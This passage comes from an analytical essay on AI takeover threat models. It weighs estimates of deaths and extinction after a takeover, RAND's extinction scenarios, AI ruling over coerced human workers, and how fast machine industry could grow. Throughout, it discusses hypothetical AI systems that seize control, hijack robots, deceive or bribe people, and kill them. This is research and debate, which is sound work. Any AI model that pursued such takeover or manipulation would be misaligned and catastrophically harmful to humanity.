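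AgiBot, the largest producer of humanoid robots, had made 20,000 by September 2026. The company describes making a prototype and maintaining robots over the long term as "entirely separate challenges" in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* lists speed, energy use, maintenance costs and human-level dexterity among the things humanoids still have to get right to compete with ordinary factory machines and fill gaps in the workforce.

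These figures partly support each side. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong, and shipments have roughly quadrupled in a year. If output doubled annually from 50,000 robots a year, the total ever built would pass ten million in the eighth year, within Cotra's ten years. But greeting visitors at an amusement park doesn't show that a robot could repair a power line in a storm. Lee also said he would watch cost and ease of repair, which shipment counts don't measure.

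An AI might not have to build its own robots. A paper on robotics and advanced AI from RAND, an American research organisation, warns that a software update might be enough to put millions of robots under a hostile AI's control, though it says the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most settings. An AI that hijacked every robot now in use would mostly control mechanical arms fixed to factory floors, and people would still have to bring them parts. The same update would be much more dangerous in a world with a hundred million capable humanoid robots.

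### Whether an AI could kill everyone

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon's RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most extreme outcome, human extinction. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis using scenarios based on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

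In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that a nuclear war started by AI would be catastrophic but would probably leave survivors. His team did judge a pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to reach them another way. Vermeer thinks even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Ordinary climate change would also leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. The team could imagine the whole planet becoming uninhabitable only if an AI secretly organised the industrial-scale manufacture of much stronger greenhouse gases.

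That scenario comes closest to the idea that harm compounds, because the damage would depend on how much industry the AI controlled. The AI would also need a large workforce to run the chemical plants, either robots or people who didn't understand what the plants were for.

The team concluded that an AI would have to do four things to cause extinction: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and keep working without human support. Society would collapse before the last survivors died, so an AI that couldn't maintain its own power supply might kill most of humanity but shut down while some people were still alive. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the study found that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own but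 could still cause considerable devastation.

The requirement that an AI must aim at extinction fits the study's question of whether a deliberate attempt could succeed, but not the argument that people would die as a side effect of expansion. Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, but the team didn't study an industry that kept growing for other reasons until it had used up the farmland. Such an industry would still need to run without people by the end, so the requirement to operate without human support applies whether extinction is deliberate or a side effect.

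The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take control. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's 9 million. An AI might not need even that much violence if it could manipulate people through the media, or steal money and hire them. Once in control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else.

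The objection is right about the order of events, and it weakens any argument that takeover is hard because extinction is hard. But it doesn't show that an AI in control would go on to kill everyone. The occupiers of the Netherlands wanted the country's farms and factories to keep working, and an AI that still needed human labour would have a similar reason for restraint.

### An AI that rules over human workers

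Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. In Asterisk, she and Lee discussed an extreme version, in which people wearing head cameras and earpieces do whatever an AI tells them. They wouldn't need much training, because the AI would supply the expertise. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

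AI Impacts considers whether an AI could enslave or persuade the people it needs, and replies that it would have to win the cooperation of a very large and scattered group. But most of the miners, engineers and electricians who keep today's computers running cooperate for pay rather than a shared purpose, and many don't know where their products end up. An AI that controlled enough companies might keep the same people at work by continuing to pay them. It would have more trouble once they knew they were working for an AI, particularly if they suspected that it planned to replace them.

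One of the sharpest disagreements between Cotra and Lee is over how many people such an AI would need. Cotra asked whether millions of robots might need only thousands of people to help them. Lee thinks the number would be much higher, and once suggested tens of millions. People climb telephone poles, cut timber and crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables, and these jobs are spread all over the world. Even if a robot at a mine in Chile can do 99% of the work, someone still has to be there to do the rest.

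Cotra's informed guess is that AI needs tens of millions of people today. She would like researchers to map the whole production chain, from mines to data centres, and to track how that number changes. Nobody seems to have done this in the detail she wants.

Even if this argument is roughly right, an AI's need for workers would give most people only weak protection. If an AI needed fifty million workers, that would be about 0.6% of the world's population. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and teachers, and many would refuse to work if the AI killed their families, so it would have to keep several times that many people alive. The total could still be far below eight billion. An AI that depended on human labour would lose workers it needed if it destroyed society suddenly, but one that knew which jobs mattered might let a great many other people die.

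In this middle case, the measures of harm would move separately. People would lose control completely from the start. There might be few deaths for years, and damage to the habitat would have to stay within what the workers could survive. The AI's industry could still grow quickly, but only as far as the available human labour allowed.

The ceiling on harm would rise as the AI used its workers to build robots that needed less human help. Cotra worries especially about the stage when the AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, because a small group of willing or coerced helpers could then be enough. An AI that faced strikes or sabotage would have a strong reason to reach that stage quickly. If Cotra is right about robots, the AI's dependence on people could end within a decade. If Lee is right, an AI that took control today might need large numbers of people for another fifty years,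 and they would have that long to use its dependence against it.

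## The case that harm levels off because people are cheap to spare

An AI with enough robots wouldn't need human workers, so it would have no practical reason to keep people alive. It might do so anyway, because sparing them would take only a tiny share of its resources. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on deaths from AI takeover, and Paul Christiano make this argument. Machine industry could then keep growing across the solar system and beyond while the human death toll stopped rising.

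Neither of them finds this very comforting. Greenblatt expects that survivors would be disempowered and that the future would probably be much worse than it could have been. His argument is mainly about deaths, and it depends on how few resources it would take to spare people and on whether an AI would want to use even those.

### What sparing people would cost

An AI that expanded as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, so it would have to slow down for a while to keep people alive. Greenblatt thinks this delay would be the AI's main loss from sparing people. He guesses that it would probably last less than a month and very likely less than a year. Christiano's guess is also closer to a month than a year.

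A delay costs resources because the universe is expanding. Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and every year some of them pass beyond the reach of anything that sets out from Earth. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) calculates that something leaving today at the speed of light could eventually cover about 16.6 billion light-years, measured in today's distances. Waiting a year uses up one light-year of that. The volume within reach depends on the cube of the radius, so for short delays

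share of resources lost ≈ 3 × d / 16,600,000,000,

where d is the delay in years. A year's delay costs about one part in 5.5 billion, and a month's delay about one part in 66 billion. Slower spacecraft wouldn't change these fractions much, because they would reach less in total but also lose less by waiting.

The AI would give up far less by supporting people afterwards than it would lose from the delay. Greenblatt estimates that giving them a whole star after a few decades would take much less than one part in 10^20 of the AI's resources. This assumes that the AI doesn't especially want the stars closest to Earth.

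### The Earth, shelters and digital copies

The option that would set the AI back most would be to keep the Earth in good condition and do more of the building in space. Greenblatt thinks this would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably by less than one. A three-year delay would mean losing about one part in 1.8 billion. One commenter suspected the delay would matter more, because an AI that had to start from the Moon and then Mercury might grow much more slowly than one that used the Earth as raw material.

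An AI could instead put people in shelters. It would expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build them, pausing if heat or pollution threatened to kill people before they could move in. Once everyone was inside, it could finish using up the planet, so the death toll might level off long before the damage to the habitat did.

Scanning people's brains and keeping them as digital copies might take the fewest resources. Greenblatt estimated in his notes that it would take around a trillionth of the AI's resources, equivalent to a delay of about two days. He later said that rounding people up for scanning might take about as long as rounding them up for shelters. If so, an AI that cared at all about what people wanted would have little reason to choose scanning.

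The copies might not count as survivors. Greenblatt counts scanning someone without consent as death if the person wouldn't accept it on reflection, and he says the same of a copy that the AI stores and never runs. Another commenter thought that many religious people would find being scanned and traded to aliens more frightening than ordinary death. If an AI scanned everyone and then took the Earth apart, people would disagree about whether the death toll had stayed at zero or humanity had gone extinct.

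### Why an AI might pay

Christiano thinks an AI might care about people a little. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he points out that most societies would spend much more on all sorts of goals. People try to preserve the environment and to treat fictional characters well, and they respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to form in a similarly messy way. People would have created the AI and interacted with it, so he finds it hard to be confident that it wouldn't care about them at all.

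Other beings might also reward an AI for keeping people alive. It might meet aliens as it spread through space, and some might care what had happened to the species that built it. Greenblatt also takes seriously what philosophers call acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something the other wants because they predict that the other will do the same. In a related example from Christiano, a civilisation that had kept control of its own AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had taken over, then reward those that treated their creators kindly. A real AI couldn't be sure that it wasn't in such a simulation, and sparing people would be a precaution that took few resources.

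This argument makes human survival depend on a lot of assumptions. Beings elsewhere would have to care about people in our position, have no better use for their resources, and want people kept alive in a form that those people would choose. The AI would also have to find this reasoning persuasive. But sparing people would take so little of the AI's resources that a small chance of a reward might be enough.

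### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt guesses that there is an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to spare people, and a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough. The chance that industrial expansion would spare most people is then

0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68,

or around 70%. He also gives a 30% chance to a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would overcome most of the obstacles. That lowers the 20% to about 15%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which helps a little more. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

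He then adds two other causes of death. An AI might want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounted to killing them, perhaps because its training left it with a strange preference about humans. He thinks this adds an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. The takeover itself might also be violent. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill around 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

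Put together, this gives about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, around 35% of people die on average, which adds about 25 percentage points. The expected share of people who die, given a takeover, is therefore around 50%. This is an average over very different outcomes, so it doesn't mean that he expects half of humanity to die and half to live.

All these inputs are his guesses, and his views have changed. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered it to about 20%. In a later discussion of his notes, he grew more pessimistic about industrial expansion and raised his estimate of the chance that a takeover would kill more than half of humanity, or do something similarly bad to them, from 25% to perhaps 35%.

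In that discussion he also estimated two motives for sparing people separately. He gave a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would make it worthwhile, if the AIs cared about such trade and nobody offered more for some other outcome. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one holds would be about 84%, close to his original 85%. But he accepts that they are correlated, since both would probably fail if hardly anyone in the universe cared about beings like us.

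### When a small motive wouldn't be enough

The 20% in the calculation covers three main exceptions. The first is impatience. The tiny fractions above assume that an AI values a galaxy it will reach in a billion years as much as one it could have tomorrow. Greenblatt says a small motive to spare people might fail if the AI considered a month's delay a loss of much more than one part in a million. An AI that valued resources 0.01% less for each year it had to wait would exceed that threshold, and human investors are far less patient.

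But an AI that impatient would care little about distant galaxies, which would take millions of years to reach. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would generally gain less from a takeover and be more willing to make deals with people beforehand. So although impatience makes people less likely to survive a takeover, it may also make a takeover less likely.

Competing AIs could have to give up much more to spare people if they couldn't agree to pause together. Suppose two AIs each own half of the world's industry and double their factories every month. If one stops for a month to protect people, it ends up with only a third of the total. It has lost a large part of what it wanted, even though the AIs as a group have lost almost nothing. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

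Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, one of the main reasons for an AI to hurry would disappear soon after the takeover.

The last exception is that an AI might care slightly about people but never act on it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, even when they take little effort. A company might sincerely prefer not to disturb a rare beetle on a building site, but nobody has the job of checking for beetles. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion would be better placed to handle such priorities, and that this failure is plausible but unlikely.

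### Soares and Christiano on indifference

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI that doesn't care about people at all would burn living things for fuel as well as collect the Sun's energy. He recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, but says he hasn't checked the calculation for years. Even an AI that never touched the biosphere could freeze it by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors.

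Christiano replied that the energy in living things was negligible compared with the benefit of developing at full speed, and that even this benefit was tiny as a share of the universe. He argued that with so little to gain, even a slight preference about people would decide whether an AI spared them, and that Soares had not addressed whether an AI would have such a preference.

Soares agreed that this needed a separate argument and added a line to the post to clarify its scope. He thinks getting a very capable AI to care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around. For people to survive for the same reason, an AI would have to enjoy having them around more than whatever it could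 make out of the same matter.

Soares also thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he expects it to build an improved imitation of us, which he would count as killing us. So he and Christiano may disagree less about whether an AI would have a preference involving humans than about whether the people already alive would satisfy it.

Soares and Yudkowsky develop this point in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI has millions of preferences and spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". They think its other preferences would probably distort this one. People who want to preserve nature might still edit out the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise alter the people it kept. The AI might also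 grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them because they are so numerous.

These examples illustrate possible outcomes, not how likely they are. They show that an AI could care a little about people without leaving them alive and free. Greenblatt's estimate depends mostly on people surviving in a form they would recognise, which is easier to achieve than giving them a good life. Many of the listed outcomes, including some terrible ones, would meet that condition.

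### The sunlight argument

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky gives another reply to people who expect an AI to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compares the AI to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would give up that share of the energy if it left a gap for the Earth. The same share of Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

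People might hope to buy the sunlight with their labour. The economic principle of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and a less productive one needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, the first needs only 25 hours and the second 45.

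But the example assumes that both countries will go on existing. It doesn't show that a worker's output is worth more than the resources that keep the worker alive. Comparative advantage didn't save the horses, because their work became worth less than their upkeep. Similarly, if people could turn $77 worth of sunlight into goods that the AI valued at $10, the AI would do better to take the sunlight.

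Yudkowsky's argument works against the claim that a large solar system would make an uncaring AI safe, which he says is all it addresses. It does little to weaken Greenblatt and Christiano's case, which relies on the AI having some motive to spare people. Yudkowsky also points out that an AI that did care would need little energy to keep people alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs roughly 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

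Part of his reply does bear on the idea that an AI might care about people by chance. If Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. Likewise, an AI with a billion tiny concerns might still have none about people. Christiano would presumably answer that people aren't a random choice for an AI they built.

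### A small share can be a large price

A sharper objection came from a commenter on Redwood Research's notes, who thought Greenblatt had confused caring slightly about something with being willing to spend a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than setting aside 1% for apples.

Suppose that an AI could reach ten billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars in each. If it delayed by a month, it would lose one part in 66 billion of them, or about 15 billion stars. An AI willing to give up at most a million stars to save humanity would let everyone die rather than wait the month. But an AI willing to give up a billionth of whatever it had would easily spare people, because that share would be a trillion stars.

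Greenblatt replied that he meant the second kind of caring, which he finds fairly natural. He said that even people who try to do the most good they can probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. The commenter agreed that people often behave like this but thought it a poor description of AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for getting results. Another commenter argued that a mind that ignored such large differences in scale would be worse at many other tasks, so training would tend to remove the habit.

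Given the physics, sparing people would take a tiny fraction of the resources available to an AI on almost any assumptions, as long as the AI is patient and has no serious rivals. The most important disagreement seems to be over whether an advanced AI would think about people in terms of fractions. Nobody knows, and the behaviour of today's systems is weak evidence of how an advanced AI would trade human lives against galaxies.

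Some readers of the notes put the chance of a sufficient motive far below Greenblatt's 85%. One gave at most a 10 to 15% chance that the AI would care even a little, including about 1% for preferences from training and 5 to 10% for trade with aliens. Another put the chance of saving people from something like death at no more than 50% for trade and about 25% for niceness, and would personally have gone much lower on both. Replacing 85% with 12.5%, the middle of the first reader's range, lowers the chance that people are spared in Greenblatt's calculation from 68% to 10%. His optimism about industrial expansion therefore depends almost entirely on his estimate of motive.

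### Whether people would fight back

John Clark Levin, another critic of Greenblatt's estimates, thinks people would fight desperately if industry were about to make the Earth uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. To kill billions as a side effect and leave the rest alone, an AI would have to care enough about people to avoid a war of extermination but too little to avoid the side effect, which Levin thinks is a narrow range.

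He also argues that societies keep deaths low until their defences fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy for years, but a massacre may follow the army's defeat. He compares takeovers to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of the fatal ones, about half kill everyone on board, and few kill around half of the passengers.

On this view, the death toll after a takeover would jump suddenly, much as in the darker ending of *AI 2027*. Greenblatt's cases in which a large minority dies and the rest survive would be rare.

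Levin's argument is most convincing for an AI that is only slightly stronger than humanity. A much stronger one might not need to kill anyone to stay in control. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to nearly eliminate the risk of serious trouble from people. Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that several AI guards for every person would take few resources compared with keeping the people alive. Greenblatt points out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, although his critics reply that coup leaders usually need a population to rule. The airliner comparison is also weak, because passengers share one cabin and one impact, while people are spread across a planet.

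Levin also raises an objection that doesn't depend on the AI's strength. Greenblatt imagines an AI that weighs human lives against distant galaxies, but Levin says that when today's systems defy people, they are usually hallucinating or have slipped into a malicious persona. An AI that took over in that state might kill people even when doing so was harmful and risky for the AI itself.

| Source | Estimate | Conditional on |
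|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Billions of deaths: closer to 50% than 99% | A takeover |
| Redwood Research (Greenblatt's notes) | Extinction: about 25%; expected deaths: about 50% of people | A takeover by misaligned AIs |
| Redwood Research (Greenblatt's later comment) | More than half of people die, or suffer something as bad, from industrial expansion: about 35% | A takeover by misaligned AIs |
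| *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares) | Everyone dies; no probability given | An AI that is indifferent to people |
| Levin | Extinction or a few people in zoo-like conditions: 29%; between 1% and 99% die: 8%; fewer than 1% die: 63% | The development of superintelligence, with or without a takeover |
| Levin | Expected deaths: about 89% of people | A takeover |

Levin's 89% is the figure to compare with Greenblatt's 50%. His more hopeful 63% includes cases in which the AI is well behaved or people keep control of it. One can reproduce the 89% by counting as takeovers only the 37% of cases in which more than 1% of people die, and assuming that half of humanity dies in the middle group: (29 + 4) / 37 ≈ 0.89. If that is how he reached it, he has left out takeovers that kill hardly anyone, which are the cases in which the AI would have had to give up the least to spare people.

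## How fast an industry run by machines could grow

Greenblatt's guess that an AI could shelter everyone with about a month's delay makes sense only if the AI's industry would grow very quickly. The same is true of the fear that factories would take over the farmland before people could respond.

Growth that fast would require an industrial explosion, meaning rapid growth of physical production once robots and factories can make more robots and factories without human labour. Two studies estimate that such an explosion could have a doubling time of about a year. Both assume that machines can already do all the work, a point on which Cotra and Lee disagree, so the estimates apply only once machines can do so.

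### Why workers limit growth today

An economy that already employs nearly everyone has few spare workers to staff new factories. Giving each worker more machinery raises output, but only up to a point. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses this to explain why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and why most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out equipment.

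Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, asks what would happen if AI could do whatever human workers do at a competitive cost. Robots need much the same parts as cars, so factories could build them roughly as they build cars. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Robots could then staff new factories, and the factories' owners would have a reason to reinvest most of what they made.

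### Binder's calculation

Binder relies on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The US government's tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate how fast such an economy can grow, at most, if it reinvests everything it makes.

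The calculation looks for a mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate, g:

x = Ax + gBx.

Here x is the list of what each industry produces in a year. A records how much of every product an industry uses up in making a dollar's worth of its own, such as the steel in a car. B records how much equipment and building it must have in place for each dollar of yearly output. The equation divides all production between those two uses and leaves nothing for people to consume. Rearranging it gives

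(1/g)x = (I − A)^(−1)Bx,

where I is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number one. So 1/g is an eigenvalue of (I − A)^(−1)B, a number by which that matrix multiplies some mix of outputs without changing its proportions. The largest eigenvalue is the one to use, because its mix has every industry producing a positive amount. The maximum growth rate is one divided by it.

An economy with two industries, steel and machinery, is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that a dollar's worth of machinery contains 50 cents' worth of steel, and that steel needs only ore, which is free. A steel mill needs $2 of machines for each dollar of yearly output, and a machinery factory needs $1. With steel first and a semicolon between rows,

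A = (0, 0.5; 0, 0), B = (0, 0; 2, 1), (I − A)^(−1)B = (1, 0.5; 2, 1).

The eigenvalues of the last matrix are 2 and 0, so g is 0.5 per year.

Ordinary bookkeeping gives the same answer. Suppose an economy makes $100 billion of steel and $200 billion of machinery a year, and all the steel goes into the machinery. The steel mills and the machinery factories each hold $200 billion of machines, so a year's production adds 50% to the total stock of $400 billion. With continuous growth, the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.4 years. If a tenth of the machines wore out every year, $40 billion of the new machines would replace old ones, and the doubling time would rise to 1.7 years.

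Binder does this for the whole American economy, including wear, and finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years when construction delays are included. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), gives the growth rates step by step. The table converts these rates into doubling times in years.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
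|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing have a realistic cost | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Equipment takes a month to arrive, buildings six months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

In the article, Binder says that an economy reinvesting only half its output would double every 20 months. That is shorter than the doubling time in the last row, apparently because the estimate starts from a ten-month doubling time with no construction delays. An AI that had taken over would have no customers to satisfy or voters demanding a share. Unless it chose to support people generously, the earlier rows describe its situation better.

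The result doesn't depend much on American data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser tables for 18 rich countries and got an average of 1.3 years, ranging from 1.0 for France to 1.8 for Germany. These figures exclude Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data.

The growth rate depends more on the price of robots than the article suggests. Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly. In his technical tables, however, such an increase lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years when plants run as they do now. After ten years, the economy would be 27 times its original size instead of 270 times. The tenfold case isn't far-fetched, since the series prices today's humanoid robots in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

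Some of his other assumptions are cautious. The 2017 tables describe factories designed around people, with offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments that robots wouldn't need. They also describe machines built to last for decades, which wastes material if the economy doubles every year and most machines are new. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder corrects for both and lets each industry use whichever methods best suit cheap labour, some from as early as 1947. Old steel mills, for example, employed many more people but used less machinery per ton, which is an advantage if the workers are mass-produced robots. This gives a doubling time of four to eight months, using only technology that people have already operated. He calls this part a grab bag of effects, each uncertain. For example, his estimate of how far industries would replace machinery with cheap labour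 extrapolates from evidence on small wage changes to an enormous one.

### The slow start

All these figures are for an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries, and no real economy does. Machinery is about 1% of American output today and would be 17% in Binder's fastest-growing version. Construction would rise from about 5% to almost 20%. Until that shift was complete, the economy would not have enough of the tools needed to make other tools.

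The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift, holding people's consumption at today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start out so small. Electricity production grows slowest because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment for what it produces. It takes about four years to double the first time and about two more to double again. The number of robots goes from almost none to tens of millions in the first few years. If people kept consuming 70% of output and every new plant took a year to start working, electricity production would still double within seven years.

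The first four years after full automation might mislead people living through them, because the next four would look very different. Power use would perhaps double in the first four years, which a country can manage without explosive growth.

### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) get a similar doubling time from much simpler arithmetic in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they wrote for the research organisation Forethought and labelled a rough research note.

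Davidson and Hadshar divide the explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, much as in the arrangement Cotra and Lee discussed. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better direction might make workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and the number of manual workers might double as people left office jobs. This gain would come only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and the factories begin to copy themselves. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines build larger objects.

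The one-year estimate is for the start of the robot stage and comes from two methods. One compares the value that US manufacturing adds in a year with the value of its buildings and equipment. The note gives $2.6 billion of value added in 2022 and $5.4 billion of capital, so the sector would take about two years to produce as much capital as it holds. Both figures must be in trillions, because Binder's series puts all private equipment and structures in the United States at about $27 trillion, and $5.4 billion would be 0.02% of that. The mistake doesn't change the answer, which depends only on the ratio. The note's summary also inverts the formula, giving output divided by capital, but the worked examples use the correct version.

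Davidson and Hadshar then shorten the two years to one or less, because AI could run factories through the night and manage them better. But the ratio covers only manufacturing. The mines and power stations that supply it would have to double as well, and power stations take especially long to recoup what goes into building them. Binder's tables include these suppliers, so his version is better. Davidson and Hadshar's note thanks Binder and a colleague for suggesting the approach, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker support than it looks.

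The other route starts with a single robot. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and did twice as much per hour as the average person, could do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think this is too simple, because today's price is based on using a factory that already exists. If companies normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years, and the robot population doubles every year, each robot's share of that cost is about ten times larger. Building new factories in a few weeks would also be extremely expensive, if it were possible at all. These corrections bring the doubling time to between one and two years. Removing human engineers' salaries brings it back to about a year. They put less weight on this approach than on the other one.

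Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of roughly a year in their main text, but their appendix ends with the vaguer "on the order of a few years". The precedents fit the vaguer figure better. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled about every two years when demand was high, and those industries could draw on a wider economy that wasn't also doubling at that pace. By Davidson and Hadshar's count, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

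### Growth that speeds up

Products usually get cheaper to make as factories make more of them, a pattern known as a learning curve. Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates of how many times production has to double before the cost halves. The figure is about three for the economy as a whole, between two and ten for energy industries, and only 0.2 for Moore's law, the long improvement in computer chips. They expect robots and other machines to need between one and five doublings. Once a robot takes half as many resources to make, the same industry can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles and the doubling time halves.

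Suppose the number of robots takes one year to double at first, and this doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take 3 years, the next three take 1.5 years and the three after that take 0.75 years. After five and a quarter years there are 512 times as many robots, compared with about 38 times as many if the doubling time had stayed at one year. If the pattern continued, there would be infinitely many doublings within six years. That is impossible, so the doubling time must stop halving at some point, and the question is how early.

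Building time might make it fail quite early. The third part of Binder's series includes a simple one-industry model of this. If each unit of capital produces a units of new capital per year, and new capital takes L years to start working, the growth rate satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL).

With no delay, g equals a, so an eightfold improvement makes growth eight times as fast. With a half-year delay, raising a from 1 to 8 raises g only from 0.70 to 2.40. The doubling time falls from about a year to three and a half months, compared with a fall from eight months to one without the delay. A robot that costs an eighth as much still can't start work until the factory is finished. Learning can shorten the delay too, but Davidson and Hadshar's curves measure cost, which can fall without building times falling too.

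They also extrapolate the curves from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots to a billion times as many, which is about where they think energy would run short. At that point the doubling time is a few days on the slowest curve, a few hours on the middle one, and less than a second on the fastest. No industry that moves ore could copy itself in under a second, and a method that gives this answer at one end of its range deserves little trust in the middle. They also warn that some other kind of equipment with a less favourable curve could slow the growth of the whole industry.

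### Flies, rats and plastic solar panels

Davidson and Hadshar use the growth of living things to estimate how fast a robot population could ever double. Some bacteria double in hours. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, and both have brains, so machines of similar complexity might be able to follow instructions. Davidson and Hadshar therefore put the shortest possible doubling time for robots at days or weeks.

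Living things show that matter can copy itself that quickly. But a laboratory fruit fly is kept warm and fed, and it only has to make more flies. An industry has to start from rock and make furnaces, lathes, chips and the machines that make each of these. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that flies may be too weak and simple to rebuild an economy, and that nobody has a way to program them. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder rejects algae as a comparison on similar grounds. Algae double every couple of hours in good conditions, but they can't generate electricity, maintain large stable structures or carry energy over long distances.

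Binder instead derives a limit from energy. A power system has to produce as much energy as went into building it before it can supply the energy for a copy of itself. If that takes p years, the economy can't grow faster than 1/p. For an all-electric economy running on today's solar panels, p is about 1.6 years by his calculation, so the doubling time can't be less than 1.1 years however cheap everything else becomes. *Energy and Growth* (Lemoine 2025) uses economic theory to reach a related conclusion, that growth can't continue unless energy sources return enough energy for what goes into them. It also finds that only a manufactured source such as solar panels can fuel growth in the long run. The panels have to come from robots that are themselves made from robots and energy, unless the energy inputs for making the panels are easy to substitute and return enough energy themselves.

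Most of the material in a solar panel is there to help it survive 25 years of weather. Binder designs one to last only one year, a sheet of plastic film that a machine would unroll over the ground and staple down. He finds that a system of these panels, simple iron batteries, power lines, and the factories that make them could double in ten days to a month.

This is an upper limit on growth in one sector, energy, not a forecast for the whole economy. The design uses a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests and would have to last a year. Binder had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, estimate the lightest factories that could do the job. He thinks robots, vehicles and chips might limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are longer, but he has no comparable calculation for them. A doubling time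 of weeks is compatible with the physics of power generation, but nobody knows whether humans or machines could design an entire industry that grows that fast.

### Work that machines can't do

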